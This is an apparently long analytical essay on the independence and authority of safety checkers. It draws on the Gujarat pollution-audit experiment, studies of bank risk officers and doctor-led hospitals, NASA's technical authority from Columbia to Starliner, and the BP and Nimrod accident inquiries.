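The best evidence on independent roles comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its High Court has required the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under strict formal rules, every audit team needed a new certificate from the state regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose his certificate. But an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then around $800, and plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

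*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment with a different arrangement, which the researchers persuaded the regulator to try. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant had to accept the auditor, and a central fund paid him a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, so that the most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

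Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. The plants' auditors did not expect this. They had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19 per cent belonged, presumably because a modest pass attracts less attention than a very clean result.

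The table covers all the pollutants together, and I have worked out its percentages from the regression results of Duflo and colleagues.

| | Within the limit, by auditors' reports | Within the limit, by re-measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Under the old rules, 44 of every 100 readings were over the limit, and the auditors passed 29 of those, or about two-thirds. Under the new rules, they passed roughly one in seven of the readings over the limit. This change in a reviewer's error rate is much larger than most of those in the earlier numerical examples, although the calculation ignores any readings within the limit that auditors wrongly failed.

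In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain that difference. Most of the bias in Gujarat disappeared once the client no longer chose or paid the auditor and someone else was checking the auditor's work. Some earlier writers had argued, by contrast, that an auditor deeply involved in a client's interests finds it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

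About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants just above it.

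The experiment changed several parts of auditors' independence at once, which limits what a safety organisation can copy from it. Plants could no longer appoint their auditors or set their pay. Auditors were paid enough to do the measurements, and their work was re-checked. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who expects re-checks but still needs plants to hire him has a reason to keep a reputation for leniency, and one who gets a higher fee but no re-checks could keep the money without doing the measurements.

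There is limited evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the higher fee. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Because the bonus began at all of these plants at the same time, this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it fits the theory that a checker needs a reason to look for faults as well as freedom to report them. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain much, because the researchers estimated that honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual one.

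A company could easily copy the appointment and payment rules, but re-checking would be harder. The colleges could repeat a sulphur dioxide measurement and compare it with a legal limit, whereas nobody can repeat a judgement about a new kind of failure and score it within a fortnight. The Gujarat method therefore suits routine inspection, but an engineer looking for an unknown fault would need some other incentive.

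The auditors also had no veto. They reported to a regulator that had disconnected the power or water of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the experiment. If no one had been willing to act on the reports, making them more honest might have changed nothing at the plants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new arrangement at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors.

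Non-experimental studies of credit-rating agencies make a similar comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the bundles more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

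### The standing of risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a safety engineer's. The officer monitors risks across the whole bank, while traders and executives earn bonuses by taking them. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which banks had taken too many risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which owned 78 per cent of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and other filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of the strength of each bank's risk management. Four of its six components concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether an independent director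 on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

They measured danger by a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, about twelve days. The mean loss was 4.7 per cent a day. When they compared different banks, an index one standard deviation higher went with a 5 per cent smaller loss the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the loss was 13 per cent smaller, which would reduce a typical bad day's loss from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent. In the crisis, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 lost about 11 per cent less on their worst days. These banks also had fewer bad loans and better share returns.

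Strong risk management did not seem to cost the banks much in ordinary times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a higher index earned more on their assets in both normal and crisis years, and that their share returns in normal years were no different from those of other banks. If their risk officers were blocking many profitable and harmless deals, their earnings would probably have been lower. This is some of the only statistical evidence on needless holds, though it is indirect.

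A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer's power may be a result of the bank's caution rather than the cause of its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in their own data. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the years afterwards, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk apparently changes slowly, even after a bad loss.

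Comparing each bank with itself controls for any attitude that stays constant, but a bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, a figure that a change in the bank's own attitude should not affect. Stronger risk management was still linked to smaller losses. However, banks of similar size may have changed together in other ways, especially as Congress relaxed the rules on what banks could do in 1999. The researchers conclude only that changes in appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result.

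It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, smaller crisis losses were associated mainly with the board's oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure on its own had a statistically significant link to losses. Their index leaves out whom the risk officer reported to and whether he could stop a trade. A risk officer among the five best-paid executives has high standing, but he may owe it entirely to the chief executive. The study therefore supports giving safety staff high rank and an attentive board, but provides less evidence about the value of independence.

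Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied reporting lines in a sample of 372 American banks. They used governance data from 2006 and measured share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Having the risk officer among the top executives, as only 49 of the banks did, made no clear difference.

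Among the bank statistics, this is the closest to a comparison between an independent role and one inside the product line. The reporting lines date from before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. But a board that was already worried about risk would be more likely to ask for direct reports. Aebi and colleagues could also compare the banks in only one crisis, and any bank that had stayed out of American mortgages, for whatever reason, would have looked well governed in 2008.

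A reporting line to the board also helps only if the board wants to hear about danger, and even directors with no ties to management can care mainly about delivery. In the same study, banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to make more money for shareholders, which meant taking risks that later turned out badly.

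### Hospitals run by doctors

Most of the statistics that favour expert managers come from hospitals, where the chief executive may be a doctor or a professional manager. A doctor who runs a hospital has something like a hybrid role, because they understand the treatment and also answer for the budget.

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined the training of every chief executive at the 100 best hospitals in each of three specialties, as ranked by *US News and World Report* in 2009. Doctors ran 235 of about 6,500 American hospitals at the time. They ran 51 of the top 100 in cancer, 37 in heart care and 34 in digestive disorders. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on the ranking's 100-point quality scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer, they averaged 31.6, compared with 23.6 for the rest.

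Scores also varied far more among the doctor-led cancer hospitals than among the others, so some outstanding hospitals probably raised the average. To check whether a few all-round leaders produced the whole result, Goodall dropped every hospital that appeared in more than one specialty, and the pattern remained. But she had only one year's data, and the pattern may arise because famous hospitals prefer to appoint doctors, or because ambitious doctors prefer to run famous hospitals. The ranking makes this problem worse, because the score partly reflects a hospital's reputation among specialists and its resources. Goodall says her results do not prove that doctors are the better leaders.

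Nine years later, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance revisited* (Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann, 2020) repeated the comparison with 370 German hospitals. It used several measures of quality and matched hospitals that were otherwise alike. Hospitals run by doctors had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients, but those run by people with degrees in economics or business had better results in hip and knee surgery and, less certainly, better finances.

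A reform in Chile allows a stronger test, because it changed who ran the hospitals. In 2004, doctors made up 99 per cent of the chief executives of Chile's public hospitals. The government then introduced open competition and higher pay for these posts, and hospitals adopted the new system at different times. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, compared hospitals that had adopted it with those that had not yet. Before the reform, 2.6 per cent of patients died. Over the next three years the death rate fell by about 8 per cent, or roughly two deaths per thousand patients.

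Muñoz and Otero ruled out several other explanations. Death rates had not been moving differently before a hospital joined, the patients were no healthier afterwards, and changing the chief executive had no effect by itself. Hospitals that reappointed the same person under the new system did not improve either, so the reform seems to have worked by bringing in different people, and probably not by making existing managers work harder for higher pay.

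The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with doctors and non-doctors who did. Nearly all of the improvement came from hospitals whose new chief executive had management training, and among these it made no difference whether the person was also a doctor. This weakens the claim that an expert in the work makes the better manager. However, able people may be more likely to study management, so the training itself may explain less of the improvement than it appears to.

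The Chilean results do not show that technical knowledge is useless in a chief executive. Many chief executives were still doctors after the reform, and those with both medical and management training did as well as any others. In *Healthy Business?*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2017) found across nine countries that hospitals closer to universities teaching both medicine and business had better management and lower death rates. Muñoz and Otero report that Janke, Propper and Sadun found little sign in England that a hospital's performance depended on who its chief executive was. They point out that the English reforms had put no special emphasis on how chief executives were selected.

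These findings may not all apply to engineering companies, because a hospital's chief executive seldom decides whether a particular operation is safe enough to go ahead, and instead influences death rates through staffing, money and organisation. In Chile the clearest change inside the hospitals was that fewer doctors left. A manager could be good at keeping experienced engineers and still give way over a single launch, as Lund did. The hospital studies also compare one kind of manager with another, and none includes a hospital where someone outside the management could stop a treatment that the chief executive wanted to continue.

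## NASA's technical authority from the Columbia accident to Starliner

None of the hospitals in those studies gave an outsider the power to stop something the chief executive wanted to continue. NASA tried to create such a power after it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and redesigned it within a few years. NASA has therefore done similar work under successive structures, and particular decisions are a better test of those structures than accident counts.

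### What the Columbia board found

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but shuttle programme managers turned them down. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

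The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised managers for expecting engineers to prove there was a danger while denying them the images that might have proved it. The burden of proof had shifted in the same way on the eve of the Challenger launch. Columbia's engineers had to rely on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried emails, but these never reached the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. The damage briefing lasted 40 minutes at the level below that team and three minutes when presented to the team itself.

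Safety staff belonged to all of these groups but hardly spoke. The board attributed their silence largely to a lack of independent funding and information. The programme they oversaw still funded them, and they could not carry out detailed analyses, so they could only endorse the programme's analysis or argue against people who knew more. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. He also ran a pre-launch review that was supposed to assess his own work independently.

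Before *Columbia* flew, NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness. But the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and decided when to waive them. Its list of critical items included 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

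The board recommended transferring ownership of the requirements from the programme to a new technical engineering authority, which alone could waive them. The authority would also analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

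The power to classify anomalies could have mattered most for *Columbia*. Two flights before its last, foam from the tank hit one of the boosters. The programme's managers restated their earlier assessments of foam and flew again. During *Columbia*'s flight, the head of the Mission Management Team looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email. An authority outside the programme could have treated the earlier strike as an anomaly and refused to allow another flight until someone explained it.

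It might also have agreed with the programme. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and both engineers and managers had grown used to it, so Vaughan's objection applies here too. The board answered that an authority needs the means to run tests as well as the power to refuse. The board tested how well the wing's leading-edge panels withstood foam, and argued that safety experts in a healthier organisation would have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

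The models for NASA's technical authority were two US Navy programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks Air Force rockets from the first design requirements to the countdown. The corporation has its own laboratories and is under no pressure over schedule or cost. The failure rate was 2.9 per cent for launches it had verified and 14.6 per cent for launches in the commercial sector. The checking may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups probably differed in many other ways, including the rockets and how much customers would pay for reliability. The figures also came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums.

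### Engineers with personal warrants

NASA first implemented the recommendation as the Independent Technical Authority. The Administrator, who heads the agency, delegated authority over technical requirements to the Chief Engineer, who delegated parts of it to named experts called warrant holders. These experts received warrants because of their expertise and judgement, not because of the position they held.

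Some warrants covered a single system, with separate holders for the shuttle's orbiter, propulsion systems and ground operations, while others covered an engineering discipline across the whole agency. A project team that wanted to fly a part that did not meet a standard had to apply to the warrant holder for the system concerned. The warrant holder consulted colleagues in the relevant disciplines, made sure someone had analysed the hazard, and approved or refused the exception. Warrant holders also gave their own view of the requirements at the readiness review before a flight.

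Warrant holders could not report to a programme or project manager, and a headquarters fund paid for the time they and their helpers spent on this work. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as the programme manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters. The programme manager still balanced cost against schedule.

This arrangement met most of the board's conditions for independence, but the authority had no department of its own, and NASA called it a virtual organisation. It relied on "trusted agents" at the centres who also worked for the projects. The MIT group identified this weakness when it simulated the authority.

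### The authority moves back into the engineering departments

Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, kept a separate technical authority but changed who exercised it. Starting in 2006, NASA moved this authority from individual warrant holders to the engineering departments at its centres, under the centre directors, and to a chief engineer for each project. The centres' safety offices held a similar authority over safety requirements and could waive them.

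Griffin explained the division of powers in emails to senior staff. A programme manager must meet the requirements for budget, schedule and safe operation, but may not change them, because other people set them. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe operation. The programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied. The programme and centre chains of command meet only in the Administrator's office.

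NASA made the change partly because it was short of technical expertise across the agency. It wanted to rebuild that expertise in the departments where engineers worked on the hardware, and to make whole departments responsible for requirements instead of single experts. Griffin also thought some people at the centres had misunderstood their role and believed they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve. He told them they could argue with the programmes about performance, but the officials in charge would normally decide.

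| | Before the Columbia accident | Warrant holders | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls technical requirements and waivers | The shuttle programme | Named experts appointed by the Chief Engineer | Engineering and safety departments at the centres |
| Where a dispute goes | To the programme's own managers | To headquarters | Up both chains of command, if necessary to the Administrator |
| Main weakness | The programme checks itself | The experts depend on helpers who also work for projects | The departments also supply the projects' engineers |

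The redesign addressed one danger that appeared in the simulation, that a small authority would become overworked and no longer attract good engineers. But it also put technical authority back into a matrix organisation, the kind that had failed before both shuttle accidents. A department that supplies a programme with engineers may hesitate to obstruct it. The remaining difference from the old arrangement was that a programme could no longer waive its own technical requirements.

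NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Under its rules for spaceflight programmes, a programme manager who wants to fly with a remaining safety risk must formally accept that risk, and the relevant technical authority must concur. Anyone whose life is at risk must also consent.

The dissent route begins when someone disagrees with a decision and is unwilling to support it. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and present them to the next level of both chains of command. Anyone still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the Administrator.

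### Two recorded refusals before STS-121

The new arrangement soon faced a test. In July 2005, the first shuttle to fly after *Columbia* again shed a large piece of foam. NASA removed the section of insulation it came from, but foam could still break off the smaller ramps that stopped ice forming on the tank's brackets. At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-121, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first.

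Griffin decided to fly. He reasoned that foam threatened the shuttle *Discovery* more than its crew, who could find any damage in orbit and shelter at the International Space Station until another shuttle came for them. He also had to finish building the station before the shuttles retired in 2010, and feared that a long delay would force NASA to rush the later flights. Shuttle managers argued on engineering grounds that, having just made a large change to the tank's shape, they should see how it flew before making another.

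O'Connor and Scolese agreed that the crew could return safely, and they did not try to stop the launch. *Discovery* took off on 4 July and landed without serious damage on 17 July.

Because the two men accepted that the crew would be safe, this was a much milder override than the one at Thiokol. The remaining risk was to an irreplaceable spacecraft, and perhaps to the whole shuttle programme, and an Administrator can reasonably claim the decision to accept that risk. The plan to shelter the crew had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of foam on its tank. Griffin stood above the shuttle programme, but like most executives who settle disputes between safety and delivery, he was responsible for both, including finishing the station on time.

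The structure worked because two officials outside the programme refused approval on the record, and the man who overruled them had to give his reasons in public. Anyone can now compare the refusals with what happened, although one safe landing is weak evidence that the ramps were safe.

### How Starliner came to carry a crew

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to take astronauts to the space station. In 2014 NASA gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and to SpaceX, for $2.6 billion, so that it would still have one vehicle if the other could not fly. NASA was buying a transport service and did not own the capsules. Starliner failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed test, in 2019, and thrusters failed both on that flight and on a second uncrewed test in 2022.

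On 5 June 2024, Starliner carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams into orbit for a planned visit of eight days or a little longer. As it approached the station, five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers got four of them working again, and the spacecraft docked.

In February 2025, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight, and a year later it published the team's 312-page report. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior management. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes their findings in detail. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving that problem, and the investigators concluded that in doing so it mischaracterised how serious the risk was.

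The investigators named three root causes. NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract and so knew too little about the capsule. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. The Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that managed the contract, took greater risks because it wanted two successful providers.

A technical authority's job includes judging whether hardware can fly outside its qualified limits. NASA had the offices and rules for this in 2024, and none of the three root causes was a lack of power to refuse. But a technical authority also needs enough information to judge, and Aerospace America quotes the investigators' view that NASA lacked the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". The structural failure was in the contract. A technical authority whose appointments and funding are independent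 of the programme can still know too little about a contractor's thrusters to challenge a decision.

It was harder for any structure to protect engineering decisions from the wish for two crew providers, because this was the policy of the whole agency. Bill Nelson, the Administrator in 2024, called a second crewed vehicle "very important to NASA". NASA now admits that it let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. If a technical authority had taken a dispute over Starliner to the Administrator, the decision would have fallen to someone who also wanted the capsule to succeed.

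Schedule pressure also built up over the five years before the crewed flight. The launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 of those 60 months. Witnesses often told the investigators they believed managers in the Commercial Crew Program could succeed only if Starliner launched. Engineers under those conditions have little time to reopen an old question about heat.

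### The dispute over bringing the crew home

While Starliner was docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it. A few weeks into the flight, Steve Stich, manager of the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters that the plan was for them to do so. Boeing's engineers argued that they understood the thruster problem well enough to fly the capsule as it was, according to an *Ars Technica* report quoted in *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner* (Cowing, 2024).

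Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program were signalling a return on Starliner, but that other parts of NASA involved in the decision disagreed (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*).

They first made their case in the regular meetings of the Program Control Board. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, took an informal poll there. He told SpaceNews that some people were ready to approve a return with the crew, some were against it, and others said more data might persuade them. Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, told The Space Review that when he asked people whether they had all the data they needed for a good decision, most said no.

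At that stage nobody had filed a formal dissent, because the board had not yet made a recommendation to dissent from. The dissent process protects people who object to a decision, but it leaves a gap before one is made, when the managers' working assumption can shape the tests, meetings and public statements for weeks.

New evidence then strengthened the opposition. In ground tests at White Sands, New Mexico, the Teflon in a similar thruster's valves swelled and restricted the flow of propellant. Stich told SpaceNews that this had "upped the level of discomfort". NASA feared that several thrusters might fail as the capsule slowed to leave orbit. It also had an alternative, because SpaceX's next Crew Dragon could launch with two astronauts instead of four and bring Wilmore and Williams home in the empty seats.

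NASA decided to return Starliner without its crew at an agency-wide flight readiness review on 24 August, chaired by Bowersox. NASA (2024) had announced that people could present formal dissents there. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024), Bowersox polled twelve NASA offices and officials, including all three technical authorities, four centre directors and the Commercial Crew Program. All of them supported an uncrewed return. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, said he was a little surprised that nobody disagreed.

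Starliner returned without its crew because several parts of NASA raised concerns at the programme's board, tests supported those concerns, and a review above the programme acted on them. The technical authorities spoke for themselves in that review, and nobody had to go around their managers to tell senior officials that engineers disagreed. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the dispute never reached the launch director. Caution was also easier with Starliner because another spacecraft was available. An unnecessary decision to keep the crew off Starliner would have kept the two astronauts in orbit for about six more months and taken seats from two of their colleagues.

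People could also check how the decision turned out, which is rare when someone prevents a release. Starliner flew home empty in September 2024 and landed safely, so a crew would apparently have survived. But a thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, leaving a single backup, and the investigators wrote that losing the backup would have killed anyone aboard. The thruster failure supports the decision far more strongly than the safe landing counts against it. According to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, the safety panel commended NASA's handling of the flight in its report on 2024.

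By the end of 2025 the panel was more critical. Precourt said that NASA should have ruled out a crewed return on Starliner until someone showed how to prevent the failures from recurring. Many people instead believed their task was to prove the capsule safe enough to use. Some witnesses even told investigators they felt NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe. They saw Boeing and programme managers as lobbying for Starliner. One said that arguing against them was like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to every one in case it decided the crew's return.

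Much of this was a failure to use the structure NASA had. Its rules allowed it to declare a mishap, or a "high visibility close call", soon after the thrusters failed. Either declaration would have given the safety office responsibility for the investigation. NASA had made such a declaration after the 2019 flight but did not in 2024, and the panel found that for a long time nobody was sure who owned the risk or who had the authority to decide. The rules also contributed to the problem, because an event counts as a high visibility close call only if senior leaders judge it to be one, and leaders who want a vehicle to succeed have a reason not to.

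Jared Isaacman, who published the investigators' report as the new Administrator, blamed leaders at several levels, up to and including Nelson. He said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and that senior leaders had not stepped in to refocus the teams on safety. He was judging his predecessors, and he had financed and flown on two missions of Crew Dragon, Starliner's rival. However, the investigators finished their work in November 2025, before he took office, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) shows.

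### What NASA has changed since

On 19 February 2026, NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which puts the findings into its mishap records. Isaacman promised not to fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the thruster failures and fully qualified the propulsion system. A week later, he replaced Stich, who had led the programme, and Bowersox, who had led its parent directorate. Stich moved to NASA's lunar lander programme and Bowersox retired. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* notes that the agency's announcement did not mention Starliner, and that the two men's deputies became the acting heads.

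Appointing new managers does not change the technical authorities' powers or the information they receive. Isaacman's plan to convert contractor jobs to civil service posts could improve that information, since NASA would employ more engineers who understand what its suppliers build. In its annual report, which NASA released the same month, the safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges and asked NASA to require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls. A strict requirement would remove some of the discretion that leaders had over such declarations in 2024.

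Other changes work against these. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's warning that budget cuts will shrink NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, while service contracts make it less clear who is accountable for safety. The cuts could leave the technical authority, which lacked knowledge of Starliner in 2024, with fewer people to acquire that knowledge.

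In June 2026, NASA and Boeing were still working through the issues in the investigators' report, a panel member said in Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). In late September they planned another uncrewed test flight, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026). They also intended to add crewed missions after it and certify a new rocket for the capsule, according to Dodson's *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (2026). NASA therefore still wants two providers, and its technical authorities will have to judge Starliner's next crewed flight while the agency's leaders hope they will approve it.

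## Accident inquiries at BP, the Royal Air Force, Boeing and OceanGate

NASA redesigned its technical authority because the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* told it to separate technical requirements from cost and schedule. Inquiries elsewhere have had different results. After two disasters, BP removed its safety specialists from local managers' control. The British armed forces made commanders personally responsible in law for the safety of their aircraft. Boeing employees had long approved the company's aircraft on the government's behalf, and after two crashes Congress asked how free they were to refuse approval.

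### BP's engineers and their local managers

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of the company. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. That panel, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), examined all five of BP's American refineries and found material deficiencies in their safety. BP left most decisions to the refinery managers, but the panel concluded that the company had never clearly told them what it expected on process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) or who was accountable for it.

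The Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The Independent reported that Baker's panel made ten recommendations, including extra safety training for refinery managers and an independent monitor for five years, and that BP agreed to adopt them all. But the panel had studied refineries, and BP's next disaster was the 2010 blowout of its Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico.

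The sociologist Andrew Hopkins studied both accidents and saw the same organisational structure behind them. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, which he wrote with the engineers Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo, summarises his argument. BP was among the most decentralised of the large oil companies. An engineer at one of its sites answered to the local manager, who was also responsible for production and cost. If the engineer proposed a safer method, the manager weighed it against production and cost before any senior engineer had judged whether it was technically sound. BP's few central experts wrote guidelines but did not check whether the sites followed them.

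An override in such a company is hard to see. At BP, a manager could reject a subordinate's proposal without anyone elsewhere learning that it had been made. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers argued with their managers for half an hour while NASA waited on the line. An engineer at BP would also come to expect rejection, and in Aghion and Tirole's model an engineer who expects to be overruled investigates less.

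The usual remedy is to give the safety engineer a second boss at headquarters. Monteiro and colleagues explain why this often changes little. One boss usually chooses the engineer, sets the goals and assesses the results, and the engineer naturally pays more attention to that boss. If that boss is the local manager, the experts at headquarters become advisers whom the site can consult or ignore.

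After Macondo, BP gave these powers to a central Safety and Operational Risk function. Its specialists work inside the operating units and see the plant every day, but they answer to the function's own leaders, who report at the very top of the company. BP says the specialists have "defined intervention rights" over technical and operational activities, so they take part in decisions as well as advising. Someone outside the plant decides on their promotion, and unlike the helpers of NASA's warrant holders, they do not also answer to the people they check.

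This is a sensible design, but there is little evidence for it. Specialists might not use their right to intervene, and Monteiro and colleagues do not report how often BP's have done so. A specialist who spends years at one plant may also come to accept its defects, as the booster engineers did at NASA.

Centralisation can overload senior managers, which slows decisions. Monteiro and colleagues accept that decentralised companies can operate safely, but they expect that a manager somewhere will eventually make a poor trade-off between production and safety. If each of 50 local managers had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 64 per cent. A central authority could catch many of these mistakes, but if it misunderstood a hazard, it would spread the error to all 50 sites.

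The Tokyo Electric Power Company had a related weakness before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. According to the Japanese commission that Monteiro and colleagues quote, the company's central list of risks had never included a severe nuclear accident, because the plant's own department was supposed to deal with nuclear safety. The company later set up an internal safety office that reports directly to the board. The office monitors and advises the nuclear division, which is a weaker role than the one BP gave its specialists.

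### The Nimrod Review and the duty holder

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published the Nimrod Review in October 2009.

The main judgement that the Nimrod was safe was in its safety case, a document that sets out the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

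The Nimrod had an outside checker, but the people responsible for finding the danger did not find it, so managers had no engineer's objection to override. The shuttle programme had the same weakness in the years before *Challenger*.

Money and reorganisation also affected the airworthiness system. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a part of the review on the organisational causes of the loss, examines the changes that followed a 1998 strategic defence review, the financial pressure on the ministry's logistics organisation, and what happened to earlier concerns about keeping the Nimrod fleet airworthy.

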